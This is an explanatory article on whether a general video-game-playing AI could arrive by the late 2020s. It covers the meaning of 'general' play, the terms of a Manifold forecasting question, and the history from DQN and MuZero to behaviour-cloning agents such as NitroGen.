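# General video-game-playing AI: will it arrive by the late 2020s, and what would show it?

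## What "general" means for a game-playing agent

General video game playing is the problem of building one computer program that can play many different video games, including games nobody prepared it for. The famous game-playing programs of the past each played one game. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, played only chess, and AlphaGo played only Go. The systems that later mastered StarCraft II and Dota 2, two fast and complicated strategy games, were also limited to one game each. A person who buys an unfamiliar game usually works out within an evening what the buttons do and what the goal is. Researchers and forecasters disagree about whether one AI system will do the same, across most kinds of game, by about 2028 or 2029. They disagree partly because the word "general" covers several quite different abilities.

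### How an agent plays

Breakout, a simple game that Atari released in 1976, illustrates the basic terms. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, earning points for each broken brick and losing a life when the ball gets past the paddle. An *agent* is a system that repeatedly observes a game, chooses an action and sends it to the game. In Breakout, the agent observes the picture on the screen and chooses to move left, move right or stay. One still picture doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so the agent also needs the last few frames or some other memory. Longer games pose the same problem on a much larger scale. The agent's *policy* is the learned rule, usually a neural network, that maps what it observes to what it does.

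A policy can come from *reinforcement learning*, a form of trial and error in which actions that lead to more reward, here points, become more likely. A policy that starts by moving the paddle at random sometimes hits the ball, which earns points, and over many games it learns to follow the ball. *Behaviour cloning*, which needs no score, trains the policy to predict what human players did in recorded games. The policy outputs "left" when the ball drifts left because the human players pressed left in that situation. A *vision-language model* is trained on text and images so that it can describe, reason about and respond to what it sees. It may never have practised Breakout, but its training data very likely included text about the game. To play, it needs a *harness*, the software that feeds it observations, stores its notes, gives it tools and turns its output into game inputs.

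An agent's speed also matters, because in *real-time play* the game continues while the agent decides. A model that thinks for five seconds about how to catch a falling ball will miss it, even if its plan is right.

Researchers often report a *human-normalised score*, which rescales the points so that random play is 0 and a reference human is 1 (or 100%):

(agent's score − random score) / (human's score − random score)

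If random play earns 2 points and the human 30, an agent with 16 points gets (16 − 2)/(30 − 2), or 0.5. *Sample efficiency* is how much play the agent needs to reach a given level of skill. If the developers keep Breakout out of the agent's game-play training and use it only for testing, Breakout is a *held-out game*. Playing it with no training or practice on it is *zero-shot play*. *In-context learning* is improvement during a session from what the agent has observed and noted, while its weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) stay unchanged.

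### Four claims that share a word

The most modest claim to generality is that one learning algorithm works on many games, provided it trains afresh on each. DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning system, used a single training configuration on more than 150 tasks, but *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that it learned a separate policy for each, so only the training method carried over. Even that method may need adjusting between games. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught board-game program, can learn three games to a very high standard only with input and output layers specialised for each. An older research tradition built programs that can interpret any game written in a formal Game Description Language. These programs handle new games without retraining, but somebody has to write out the rules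 first, and commercial video games do not come with such a description.

One set of weights that plays many games is a larger claim. DeepMind's Gato used a single network for Atari games, robotics tasks and language tasks, but it had trained on those tasks. Luo and colleagues treat transfer to an unseen game as an additional test. They also distinguish zero-shot play from play after fine-tuning, which is further training on the target game. Multi-Game Decision Transformers trained one network on 41 Atari games and then fine-tuned it on five others, which is evidence of how quickly a network adapts to a new game but not of how it plays one without further training.

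When people hear an agent called a "generalist", they usually take it to mean that the agent can play held-out games zero-shot. The agent in Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025), for example, plays 3D games, including some it wasn't specifically trained on.

The remaining claim is that an agent can learn a new game at a human pace. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues propose a standard for this in a 2026 paper quoted in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*. They want a system that can play any of the top 100 games on Steam, the online shop for PC games, or on Apple's App Store "after only the same amount of playing time that a human would need". ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark, tests a simpler version of this ability with small, unfamiliar games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal.

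An agent's skill at first contact and its speed of learning can vary independently, so these claims don't form a single scale. An agent with broad experience might play a held-out shooter tolerably in its first minute and be no better after ten hours, while another might play very badly at first but learn fast.

### Why a new level is not a new game

Many impressive results come from new levels or modes of a game the agent has trained on, which fall between the trained game and a new one. Suppose an agent trains on a hundred Breakout levels and then clears another with a different pattern of bricks. The paddle and ball move as before, and points still come from bricks, so the agent has coped only with a new layout. A new mode is a harder test because it can change the rewards, the opponents or some of the rules. Luo and colleagues cite Atari experiments from 2018 in which policies failed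 under changes as small as these. Success on a new level or mode does rule out pure memorisation of the training levels.

Success on new content in a familiar game is much weaker evidence of ability in unfamiliar games, because most of what a player has to know stays the same. Lumine 2 (Zou, 2026) is an agent that uses screen images to control the keyboard and mouse, and it was trained on over 10,000 hours of play across 134 games. It finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077, a long open-world action game, and then the story of the expansion Phantom Liberty, which was not in the agent's training data. The expansion has new places and missions, but the agent had already learned to shoot, drive and use the menus in the main game. On wholly unseen games such as Honkai: Star Rail, Zou claims hours of "meaningful progress" but not completion.

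The same applies to quests. Another agent, Gamer, reached about 80% and 84% of the milestones in two held-out side quests of Honkai: Star Rail, but its training data included about 1,000 hours of annotated play from that game. Luo and colleagues therefore count the result as generalisation to new tasks in a familiar game. They also describe a controlled study of 120 training configurations that suggests why the distinction matters. Early in training, the models learned interface skills that helped broadly across game worlds, but later gains were limited to the training worlds and closely related ones.

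Holding out an entire game from training is therefore a better test, though still an imperfect one. A model trained on thirty shooters can do well in a new one by walking, aiming and picking things up as usual, without reasoning about any unfamiliar rules.

### The Manifold question, clause by clause

Scott Alexander gave two definitions of general game-playing as predictions for 2028 in Astral Codex Ten's *Grading my 2018 predictions for 2023* (2023). He gave a 25% chance to the easier one, in which an off-the-shelf AI can play a random computer game against itself any number of times and must reach the level of a "mediocre human". He gave a 10% chance to the harder one, in which the AI can't practice this way and must rely on training on other games or other kinds of data to play about as well as a first-time human player and improve about as fast.

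The harder version became a question on Manifold, a site where users bet play money on future events, and traders there have put the chance at 47%. The question, *In 2028, will an AI be able to play randomly selected computer games ...*, requires an AI to succeed at a wide variety of games, such as shooters, strategy games and flight simulators. Its programmers get days, not months, to connect it to a game. Without practising first, it must play at least as well as an amateur who has not practised either ("this might be very badly") and improve at a rate within about a factor of ten of that amateur's. It has to do this over 50% of the time, so it can still pass if there are a few games it cannot learn.

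This combination is demanding. The ban on practice excludes every agent that needs retraining for each game, however strong. To match an amateur, an agent must play zero-shot, and to meet the improvement clause, it must learn at something like a human pace, so an agent that plays decently from the start but never gets better fails. But the standard of play is only that of a beginner, so an agent could crash in a flight simulator, as beginners do, and still qualify.

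*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of researchers, includes a similar milestone, in which a system must match a human novice on a randomly selected game, "including difficult ones", after less than ten minutes of game time. The system may train on other games. This wording fixes the amount of practice, which makes the milestone easier to test, but it omits the requirement to keep improving.

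Alexander does not specify how to choose the sample of games, and that choice could decide the result. One trader on Manifold guessed that about half the games on Steam are visual novels, in which the player mostly reads and picks replies. If that guess is right, an agent that can play only visual novels would score about 50% on a random sample of Steam games, but close to zero on an equal mix of shooters, strategy games and flight simulators. The top-100 list that Togelius and his colleagues propose would weight the sample towards games people actually play. The phrase "over 50% of the time" is also ambiguous. It most naturally means over half the games, but it could mean over half the attempts.

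A trader pointed out that "amateur" covers both a random seven-year-old and an adult with thousands of hours in similar games. Alexander's original phrase, "first-time human player", makes clear that the person is new to this particular game, but not how many other games they have played. For a shooter, this could easily matter more than any other choice in the test, because someone who has played ten shooters already knows most of what an eleventh requires. The question also provides no common scale for comparing a person with an agent that is bad in different ways, such as one that reads a strategy game's menus perfectly but loses every battle.

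**What counts as practice.** A language model may have read complete walkthroughs of a game without ever having played it. A forecast about the card game Slay the Spire in *Hurtling through 2026* explicitly assumes no pre-training on guides, no fine-tuning on the game, a generic harness, and about as much time to learn as the human gets. The Manifold text has only the sentence about practice, which, read literally, allows walkthroughs. These could help a lot with a popular game. Testing on newly released games would avoid the problem.

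**What the harness may supply.** The limit of a few days rules out gathering a large set of recordings and training on them. It probably restricted software more when Alexander wrote it. Luo and colleagues mention an Anthropic engineer's report that the model Fable 5.2 wrote the first version of a playable browser shooter from one prompt in about eight hours, and programmers with such a model can build an elaborate harness in a few days. Traders asked whether the AI has to see the same picture as a human player or may receive a list of enemy coordinates, and whether the harness could include an aimbot, a program that points the gun automatically. An aimbot would do a large part of the playing. Milder help also improves results substantially. The survey by Luo and colleagues describes a controlled study of the dungeon game NetHack in which a ready-made library of coded skills nearly tripled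 how far models got in zero-shot play, compared with basic actions alone.

The question's text does not require real-time play. Its examples lean towards it, since shooters and flight simulators normally run in real time, and some traders read the question that way. Today's general-purpose models do much worse under that reading. On four public benchmarks, according to Luo and colleagues, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell by 34.5 points, to 17.6, when the games kept running while it computed its next move.

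**How to measure improvement.** Traders on Manifold argued over whether the factor of ten applies to clock time or to hours of play. A limit on clock time would exclude very little, because an AI could keep pace with a human by having thousands of copies practise in parallel. Hours of play is the more sensible measure, because sample efficiency is about how much practice an agent needs. Even then, the limit is generous. Popular Science reports that a curiosity-driven learning agent may need four million key presses, or about 37 hours of play, to finish a game, while people usually grasp new mechanics in under ten hours. The comparison is rough, because finishing a game is different from grasping its mechanics, but a gap of about four to one would fit within Alexander's factor of ten.

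The deadline is also earlier than "In 2028" in the title suggests, because Alexander dated his predictions to 1 January 2028 unless he specified another date. If a system first qualified in December 2028, the title would be true but the market would still resolve "no", as one trader complained.

### Breadth and mastery

A reinforcement learning agent masters a game through millions or billions of simulated plays, and it can fit those plays too closely. NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, a summary of the paper by Togelius and his colleagues, notes that shifting the colours or positions on the screen can be enough to make a trained agent ineffective. More practice on the same game does not fix this, because the extra plays carry no information about any other game.

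A beginner's first hour with a new game offers no such repetition. The player has to arrive with useful knowledge (keys open doors, red bars usually mean health) and revise it quickly where the game differs. Togelius argued in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016) that adding more diverse games to a benchmark widens the range of cognitive skills needed to do well. Breadth is hard in that sense, but an agent could satisfy Alexander's definition and still lose to any practised human at every game in the sample. A superhuman StarCraft II program would succeed at one game in the sample at most, and even that success wouldn't count, because the definition bans practice.

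## From agents retrained for each game to one network for many

From 2013 until about 2022, most progress towards general game playing came from making one training method work on more games. But each network still began with random weights, learned a single game by playing it an enormous number of times, and could do nothing useful in any other game. Networks that play dozens of games with one set of weights came later.

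### How one network learned one Atari game

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes a type of neural-network agent, called a deep Q-network or DQN, that was tested on seven games for the Atari 2600 console. The team worked at DeepMind, a London laboratory that is now part of Google. The network received the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and produced one number for each of the 4 to 18 actions the game allowed. Each number, called a *Q-value*, is an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ (gamma) slightly below 1.

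At the start of training the Q-values are meaningless. Q-learning corrects them with a consistency condition, the Bellman equation: the value of an action should equal the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. Suppose the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*, receives reward *r* and arrives in situation *s′*. It computes a target,

target = r + γ × (highest Q-value in s′)

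and then adjusts its weights to make the squared error, (target − Q(s, a))², a little smaller.

Suppose the network gives "move right" a Q-value of 2.0 in Breakout. The agent moves right, the ball breaks a brick for 1 point, and the best action in the new situation has a Q-value of 3.0. If γ is 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 3.97, so the update raises the 2.0 part of the way towards 3.97. The 3.0 is also an estimate, and a poor one early in training, but the point for the brick comes from the game. Over many updates, the effect of that point spreads backwards from the moment the brick breaks to the paddle movements that made it possible.

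Two further techniques made this work. The agent chose all its moves at random at first, and still chose one in ten at random after a million frames, because an agent that always takes the action it rates highest never learns about the others. It also used experience replay, storing its last million frames of experience and training on random samples from them. Successive frames look almost identical, and a network that trains on them in order can shift abruptly towards whatever it is doing at the moment. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that performance deteriorated severely when DeepMind switched replay off in the later version of the agent.

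Very little of this was specific to any one game. The agent received the picture, the score, a signal when the game ended and the list of possible actions. Mnih and colleagues made one change for training, counting every gain as +1 and every loss as −1 so that the same settings would suit games with very different scoring. As a result, the agent couldn't tell a large reward from a small one. It beat earlier learning methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three.

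DeepMind's 2015 version, published in *Nature*, extended the test to 49 games. It beat earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of them, as Kumaran and Hassabis report, and in more than half it reached over 75% of a professional tester's level. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall, so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks and destroyed them. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and a network trained for one could not play another well, as *Learning to Play* points out.

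### What "human level" meant on Atari

The human-normalised score, which puts random play at 0 and the reference human at 1, became the standard way to report these results. A real example comes from MuZero, a DeepMind agent described by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. In Breakout, MuZero averaged 864.00 points, the human 30.47 and random play 1.72:

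(864.00 − 1.72) / (30.47 − 1.72) = 862.28 / 28.75 ≈ 29.99, or 2,999%

According to *Atari early* (Grace, 2020), the human baseline that agents are measured against on the original 49 Atari games came from a professional games tester. The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played about 20 episodes of at most five minutes each, without sound. Grace also found higher human scores for a few of the games with a quick online search. A score of 100% on Atari therefore means playing roughly as well as a capable person on their first evening with the game, which is far below expert play but close to the standard in Scott Alexander's definition.

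A different human baseline can also change an agent's normalised score, even when the agent's raw score barely changes. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested MuZero from the normal start of each game and again from positions taken from human play. In Ms. Pac-Man, its raw score fell by about 5%, from 243,401 to 230,650, but its normalised score fell from 3,659% to 1,518% because the human score for the second test was more than twice as high. In Boxing, by contrast, MuZero played much worse from the unfamiliar positions, and its raw score fell from 100 points to about 57.

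Averages over many games cause more trouble. An agent with 3,000% on one game and 0% on another has a mean of 1,500%, although it has learned only one of them. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, therefore also report a capped score, which counts anything above 1 as 1 and anything below 0 as 0:

capped score = max(min(human-normalised score, 1), 0)

Of the six agents compared, MuZero had the highest mean, 5,662%, and the lowest capped mean, about 90%. The capped mean is a much better guide to breadth, because playing Breakout thirty times as well as a person doesn't show that an agent can play other games.

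### MuZero, Agent57 and the price in play

Chess and Go programs before MuZero looked ahead by trying moves in a perfect simulator that contained the rules. MuZero instead learned its own model of each game. One part of its network turns recent frames into an internal state. A second part predicts the reward and the next internal state from that state and a candidate action, and a third estimates which actions look promising and how well the game will go from there. The agent chains these predictions to explore possible sequences of moves before making a real one, and in Atari it ran 50 such simulations per decision. Training compared the predictions with what happened over the following steps. The same algorithm learned to plan in Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games without being given the rules.

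MuZero still trained separately on each game. For each Atari game, Schrittwieser and colleagues ran 40 of Google's specialised AI chips (TPUs) for 12 hours, training the agent on 20 billion frames. That is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second.

Even so, MuZero scored below the human on six games, including a zero on Montezuma's Revenge. In games like that one, a player may need hundreds of correct actions to score the first point, and until then an agent that learns from points has nothing to learn from. Skiing was hard for a different reason. The game adds five seconds for each missed gate but gives the whole reward at the end of the run, so the agent has to work out which of its many earlier movements lost time.

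Agent57 addressed both problems by training a family of 32 policies in one network. Some of them received an extra reward for reaching situations the agent hadn't seen before, so they could keep learning when the score didn't change. The policies also differed in how far ahead they counted rewards, from about 100 steps (a discount factor γ of 0.99) to about 10,000 (γ = 0.9999), using the rule of thumb that rewards matter over about 1/(1 − γ) steps. A separate rule more often selected the policies that had recently earned the most points.

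That selection rule matters most for generality because it let Agent57 choose a suitable γ for each game without a researcher setting it by hand. An earlier agent, R2D2, could already beat the human benchmark at Skiing with γ fixed at 0.9999, but that setting made training unstable across the full set of games. Agent57 became the first agent to beat the benchmark on all 57 games with one training setup. It did so within 5 billion frames per game on 51 of them, but needed 78 billion for Skiing.

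| Play on one game | Frames | Time at 60 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| Practice by the human tester | about 430,000 | 2 hours |
| A common training budget for Atari agents | 200 million | 926 hours |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 10.6 years |
| Agent57, before it passed the human at Skiing | 78 billion | 41 years |

Researchers in this field have treated 200 million frames as a small budget, but it is still about 460 times the tester's practice, while the factor in Alexander's definition is about ten. The comparison is a bit unfair to the agents because the tester already knew what a ball and a ladder are, but Alexander's definition is unfair in the same way.

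Later work greatly reduced the amount of training needed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) compares Agent57 with a successor, MEME. In the game Alien, where the human score was about 7,100, Agent57 scored about 3,100 after a billion frames, while MEME scored about 41,000 after 200 million.

The 57 benchmark games look like a reasonable sample of the Atari 2600 library. Grace notes that researchers chose 50 of them at random from 123 games that met a few practical conditions, such as having a single-player mode. She guesses that a well-funded laboratory could get the same result on nearly any Atari 2600 game within a year. But after that year of development, the laboratory would still have to train separately for each game, and the controller never has more than 18 possible actions.

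### StarCraft II and Dota 2

Modern competitive games pose difficulties that Atari games don't. In StarCraft II, two players build economies and armies in real time, and each sees only a small part of the map. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the game's top league, in 2019. That same year OpenAI Five, which controlled all five heroes on a Dota 2 team, beat OG, the reigning world champions. Both agents learned largely by playing against versions of themselves, so their opponents improved as they did.

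These projects showed that large-scale reinforcement learning could cope with hidden information, long matches and human opponents, but they did little to advance the development of agents that could play many games. Luo and colleagues stress that each project relied on observations, rewards and training procedures specific to its game. For instance, both agents received structured information about the units in play through software interfaces, rather than working from the screen image alone.

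The engineering effort was also large. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) credits 14 people with developing and training the five-against-five system, after a partly different group had built one for one-against-one matches. The team also built tools for what it called "surgery", which let it change the network or the game without restarting training. A team that gets a few days to connect its AI to an unfamiliar game, as in the Manifold question, could do almost none of this.

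In *From Atari to EVE Online*, Moufarek and Bolton (2026) look back on this period from inside Google DeepMind and conclude that AI could master any game "given a clear objective and enough training". That is a fair summary of the results, though "any" is too strong. A beginner in a new game has neither, because they must work out the objective and don't have time for that much training.

### One configuration for 150 tasks

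Researchers who use reinforcement learning have to choose the learning rate, the size of the network and a dozen other settings, and a choice that works in one game can fail in the next. Some, including the developers of the Atari agent UNREAL, tuned these settings for each game. Every trial run in such a search is more practice on the game, even if the reported frame count leaves it out.

DreamerV3 removed most of this tuning. It learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what will follow from each action, and then improves its policy on imagined play inside that model. DreamerV3 uses its model mainly for this training, whereas MuZero uses its learned model to plan each move during the game. DreamerV3 kept the same configuration from task to task, but Luo and colleagues note that it learned a new world model and a new policy each time. Anything it had learned about gravity or doors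 in one game therefore had to be learned again in the next. A reusable configuration is very useful to a developer who wants a strong agent for one new game, but it doesn't help an agent that must play the new game straight away.

### Unseen games with the rules supplied

Another group of researchers had aimed for generality from the start. In General Game Playing, which dates from 2005, programs read a game's rules in a formal language. The General Video Game AI competition, or GVGAI, extended the idea of general play to simple arcade-style games. It tested each agent on games its developers hadn't seen, years before most deep-learning researchers took unseen games seriously.

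The agents could do this without training because the competition's planning format gave them a *forward model*, a function that takes the game's current state and an action, and returns the state that would follow. Suppose a monster stands to the left and a key lies to the right. The agent can try "left" in a copy of the state, where the character dies, and "right" in another copy, where the score rises. It then presses "right" in the real game. A general search procedure can test hundreds of possible futures this way in an unfamiliar game, without any concept of what a monster is.

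MuZero trained on 20 billion frames per game to learn an approximate forward model. A commercial game doesn't give the player one, and its designers usually want the player to discover by trial what the monster does. GVGAI thus shows that acting well in an unseen game is fairly manageable when the agent is given the consequences of each action. The remaining difficulties are learning those consequences from a few minutes of play, reading the screen and working the controls.

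### Old levels and new ones

An Atari game starts almost the same way every time, so a high score can come partly from memorising what works. Mnih and colleagues mention earlier agents that trained on perfectly repeatable sequences and exploited design flaws in several games. Researchers later tried to make memorisation less effective by having the agent wait a random number of frames before it took control, but even a thirty-frame wait changes the game only slightly.

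Procgen, a benchmark from 2020, tests for memorisation directly. It consists of 16 game-like environments with a generator that can produce as many levels as researchers want. They train an agent on one set of levels, then measure its score on those levels and on fresh ones from the same generator. The difference between the two scores is the *generalisation gap*. The difference is small for an agent that has learned to jump when a pit appears, but an agent that has learned to jump after 40 steps fails on the fresh levels.

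Luo and colleagues cite Procgen as evidence that an agent trained with a reusable algorithm can still fail on new levels of a familiar kind of game. Training on more varied levels is the natural remedy, but transfer to new games requires training on a variety of games. The later discussion of learning during play covers why agents that master one game so often fail to pick up another.

### One set of weights

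Training one network on many games is hard because the games share the same weights, so an update that improves the network at Pong may make it worse at Alien. DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, avoided much of this problem by learning to imitate recorded behaviour instead of learning by trial and error. It treated all its data, from Atari frames to robot movements and text, as one kind of sequence to continue.

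Multi-Game Decision Transformers, from the same year, used a related method. A Decision Transformer receives recent frames and actions together with a *desired return*, or target score, and predicts the next action based on recordings that ended with a similar score. If the recordings of Breakout include both bad and good play, asking for a high return makes the network act like the good player. But the desired return only selects among behaviours in the data. If nobody in the recordings ever dug a tunnel through the bricks, asking for a higher score won't produce that strategy, a limit that Luo and colleagues describe as missing exploration.

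The Atari recordings for both systems came from reinforcement-learning agents that had each practised one game, so the shared network still depended on an enormous amount of practice by specialists. Training on 41 games gave the multi-game version a useful starting point for fine-tuning on the five held-out games, presumably including ways of recognising moving objects and relating them to the controls.

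### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has returned to trial and error with a single network. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) presents ScaleZero, which trains one model on 26 Atari games together. An earlier system, UniZero, worked well when trained on one game at a time, but competition between games severely degraded its performance when it trained on many. The researchers therefore compare ScaleZero with 26 separately trained UniZero specialists as a demanding upper bound, so matching single-game agents was still an ambitious target in 2025.

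A year later the gap looks small, at least on average. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a human-normalised score of 110.4% for one shared model on Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows only 100,000 actions of practice per game, or just under two hours at the usual four frames per action. STORM, which trains a new model for every game, scored 114.2% when the same researchers reran it, about four percentage points higher.

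Agents that average above 100% after two hours of practice learn at a human pace on some Atari games but remain far behind on others. The uncapped mean hides this for the same reason that MuZero's did. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) gives game-by-game scores for MeanQ-BBF, a new method that trains separately on each game. On Alien it averages 1,204.5 points, the best of the four methods compared. The human scores 7,128.0 and random play 184.8, so MeanQ-BBF's human-normalised score is about 15%. On the maze game Amidar it is about 16%. The same two hours that make a person competent at Alien still leave a very good learning algorithm close to random play, whereas MEME reached almost six times the human's score after 926 hours.

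These agents also start each benchmark with no experience of other games, and researchers test them only on games they have trained on. Game2Player, an approach that Luo and colleagues described in 2026, changes both conditions. An AI system adapts web games into 568 training environments, and other AI players attempt the tasks in them. The recorded play averages about half an hour per environment and totals 307 hours, a third of what a standard Atari agent spends on one game. Training on it raised a modest-sized pretrained model's average progress from 30.0% to 53.1% on GameWorld, a separate benchmark with tasks from outside the training collection. It is still unclear how much of this gain would carry over to games whose graphics and controls are nothing like those of web games.

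## Learning to control many games from recordings of human play

Behaviour cloning trains a network to copy recorded human play, so the network does not have to learn by trial and error. Millions of people play video games, and many of them record their play, which can be used as training data. The method has become a common way to train one network on many commercial games, because these games rarely come with a reward signal or a simulator that can run billions of frames. Agents trained this way can operate the controls of hundreds of games. It is much less clear how well they play games that were not in their training recordings, and the published results on this are easy to misread.

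### From frames to key presses

A recording for behaviour cloning pairs every frame with what the player did at that moment. In one frame of a shooter, say, an enemy stands to the left, and the player holds W to walk forward while turning the mouse left. The network receives this frame, often with some earlier ones, and gives a probability to each possible input. Training then adjusts the weights so that the player's actual input becomes more probable. The usual loss is

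L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(a_t | o_1, …, o_t)

Here o_1 to o_t are the frames so far, a_t is the human's action, and π_θ is the probability that the network with weights θ assigned to that action. A frame adds 0.22 to the loss if that probability was 0.8, and 2.30 if it was 0.1. The formula doesn't include the game's score, so the loss doesn't measure whether the player won.

PC games allow many more actions than Atari games, because a player can hold several keys at once and move the mouse any distance. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, allow four keys and two mouse buttons at the same time, which gives far too many combinations for a single list. Their model therefore uses a large network to produce one summary of the intended action, and a small network to choose the four keys, two mouse distances and two buttons from it, one after another.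 The large network runs only once per frame, which makes the model about five times faster and lets it act 20 times a second on a high-end consumer graphics card.

Learning from recordings of human play is appealing because the same tools work on any game with a screen and a keyboard. Earlier projects had relied on engineering specific to each game, so Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, tried the method on twelve games, half of them published after 2010.

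### Drift and false clues

Behaviour cloning treats each decision as a separate prediction, although in a game each action affects what the agent faces next. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its decisions wrong. At 20 decisions a second, it makes a mistake every five seconds on average. Most of these mistakes do no harm, but eventually one leaves the character stuck in a corner. Experienced players seldom get stuck in corners, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get out. The agent's next guess is therefore worse than usual and may take it further from the situations in the recordings. Researchers call this drift *distributional shift*.

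*Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (2020) describes a competition entry that used behaviour cloning alone and came fifth of ten finalists. The paper mentions a remedy called DAgger, in which the agent plays and an expert supplies the right actions for the situations it reaches. Yue and colleagues used a version of this. A person watched the agent, took control when it got stuck, returned it to normal play and then gave back control, and the team trained only on the person's actions. These corrections made up less than 1% of the data. The method works only if someone can supervise the agent in that game, so it doesn't help with a game the agent has never played.

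Recordings also contain false clues. A network that learns driving from video may learn to brake whenever the brake light is on, because the two nearly always occur together, although it is the braking that turns on the light. This is *causal confusion*, and in games the false clue is usually the previous key press. Researchers at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, ran into it while building the agent they describe in *Game-TARS* (2025). Over 90% of the actions in their recordings simply repeated the one before, so a network could predict most of them without looking at the screen. They therefore gave repeats less weight:

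L = −Σ ω_t log π_θ(a_t | H_t), with ω_t = (1/2)^(k_t − 1)

H_t is the history of frames and actions, and k_t is the number of steps in a row that the action has stayed the same. If a player holds a key for four steps, those steps have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

This weighting lowered the network's overall accuracy at predicting human actions from 59% to 47%, but raised its accuracy at the moments when the action changed from 12% to 39%. The weighted network also played better, despite its lower overall accuracy. Its success rate in Minecraft fights rose from 14.5% to 22.2%, though it hardly changed in exploration and object-handling tasks.

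Larger models and more data also seem to reduce causal confusion. Yue and colleagues replaced some of the frames their model saw with frames from other scenes of the same game and measured how far its predictions shifted. A large shift means the model relies on the picture and not just on its past key presses. The shift generally grew with model size and the amount of data, except in the smallest dataset.

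But a network can attend closely to the screen and still miss the purpose of the players' actions. In one Quake maze, the player has to press three red buttons to open a door, and the model consistently failed to press them all. Walking past a button adds little to the training loss because it differs from the recorded play in only a few frames out of thousands. When the researchers added the text instruction "press the red button", the success rate rose substantially.

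### Recovering the missing key presses

There is an enormous amount of gameplay video online, but it doesn't show which keys the player pressed, and behaviour cloning can't use it without that information.

The simplest solution is to recruit players and record their inputs directly. Yue and colleagues collected more than 8,300 hours this way and released the data. But ByteDance's researchers found that small delays in the recording software made each action arrive slightly after its frame, so the picture already showed the result of the key press that the network was supposed to choose. A network trained on such data learns to infer each action from its result, which doesn't help it decide what to do next. The researchers fixed this by tracking the mouse cursor in the video and shifting the recorded inputs to match its movement.

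OpenAI's VPT (Video PreTraining), from 2022, used this kind of backward explanation. Its *inverse-dynamics model* is a network that infers an action from the frames before and after it. For example, if the view swings left between two frames, the player moved the mouse left. Inferring an action is much easier than choosing a good one, because the later frames show its effect, so the network can learn to do it from a fairly small set of recordings with known inputs. OpenAI then used the network to label about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video and trained a policy on the result. Yue, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels to Play*, applied the same idea to a range of 3D games. They added public videos with inferred actions to their own labelled recordings, and reported competent play in simple Roblox and MS-DOS titles.

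*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) takes its labels from controller inputs that players already show on screen. Some players, at first mostly speedrunners trying to finish a game as fast as possible, show a small picture of a gamepad in the corner of their videos, and its buttons light up as they press them. The team, from Nvidia and several universities, collected 71,000 hours of such video from 818 creators. Their software finds the gamepad by comparing 25 frames from each video with about 300 known controller pictures. A neural network then reads which buttons are lit and where each joystick points. The team trained this network on 8 million game frames onto which they had pasted controller pictures. They generated the inputs shown in those pictures at random, so they knew the right answer for each frame without labelling it by hand. On fresh recordings with known inputs,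 the network's accuracy on buttons was 96%, and its joystick readings had an R² of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The team had to hide the gamepad picture before training the policy, which could otherwise have copied the player's inputs from it. They also kept only stretches in which the player was acting at least half the time, because a model trained on the full collection predicted no action too often. This left about 40,000 hours. VPT had gone further and removed every moment of inaction, which ByteDance's researchers criticise, arguing that waiting is sometimes the right move.

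### NitroGen's breadth and its results

The 40,000 hours cover more than 1,000 games, but unevenly. Fifteen games have over 1,000 hours each and together account for more than a third of the total. Action role-playing games make up 34.9% of the hours and platformers 18.4%. Strategy and simulation games, which people mostly play with a keyboard and mouse, are rare in the collection, although strategy games and flight simulators are among the examples in Scott Alexander's definition.

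NitroGen's policy, which has about 500 million parameters, receives a single frame of 256 by 256 pixels. An image network turns it into 256 tokens, and a second network produces the next 16 actions in one go. Each action consists of 16 on-or-off buttons and four joystick values. For this, Magne and colleagues use *flow matching* instead of the loss given earlier. In training, they mix the human's actions *a* with random noise *ε*:

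x = (1 − s)ε + s·a

where *s* lies between 0 and 1. The network sees the frame, the mixture x and s, and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the human's actions. When it plays, it starts from pure noise and follows its predicted direction in 16 small steps. The method suits joysticks because several different actions may be good. If half the recorded players dodge a monster to the left and half to the right, a network that predicts their average runs straight into it, while flow matching can settle on one side or the other.

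DQN needed four frames to follow movement, but NitroGen uses only one. Magne and colleagues found no benefit from adding earlier frames, probably because the opening situation in their action-game tasks already makes it clear what to do. They acknowledge that the model only reacts and can't plan over long periods or follow instructions.

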